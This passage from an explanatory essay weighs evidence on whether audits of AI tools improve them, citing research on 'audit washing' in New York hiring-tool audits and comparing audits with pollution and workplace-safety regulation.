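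The fall in pollution is a weaker guide to what AI audits would achieve. Factories had a legal limit to meet, knew how to reduce their emissions, and faced a regulator that could cut off their water and electricity. A bank may not know how to stop its model omitting debts, and a voluntary standard sets no limit on how many the model may omit, so an accurate audit report would have less effect.

The workplace studies examined something closer to a bank supervisor's visit than to a certificate. They also relied on injury counts. An injured worker usually files a claim, but an applicant whom a bank unjustly refuses may never know the refusal was unjust. To repeat the studies for AI lending, researchers would need banks to keep a comparable record, such as the error rate in a random sample of decisions that outsiders had checked.

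### False credibility or a useful record?

Critics of AI audits call an audit that makes a product look safer than it is *audit washing*. Gerchick and colleagues found several examples. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Such an audit could be worse than none if it persuades an employer to stop looking for problems. Critics make the same charge against assurance cases, and the Nimrod aircraft is the standard example.

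Defenders reply that even a weak audit creates a record, a deadline and someone to hold responsible. New York's experience partly supports this. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the random scores and missing data only because the law required employers to publish audit results. State auditors then used published audits to test the department that enforces the law, which had to respond in writing.

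The deadline has worked less well. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023. Some employers posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the previous year's results.

Neither side has measured the effect it relies on most. Gerchick and colleagues documented exaggerated claims but did not test whether employers or applicants believed them, and nobody has shown that the published records led employers to fix their tools. The defenders' argument is still convincing for audits that outsiders can read in full, because readers can spot a bad one. It is much weaker for certificates whose supporting reports stay confidential, because customers see the favourable verdict but cannot find out how the auditor reached it.
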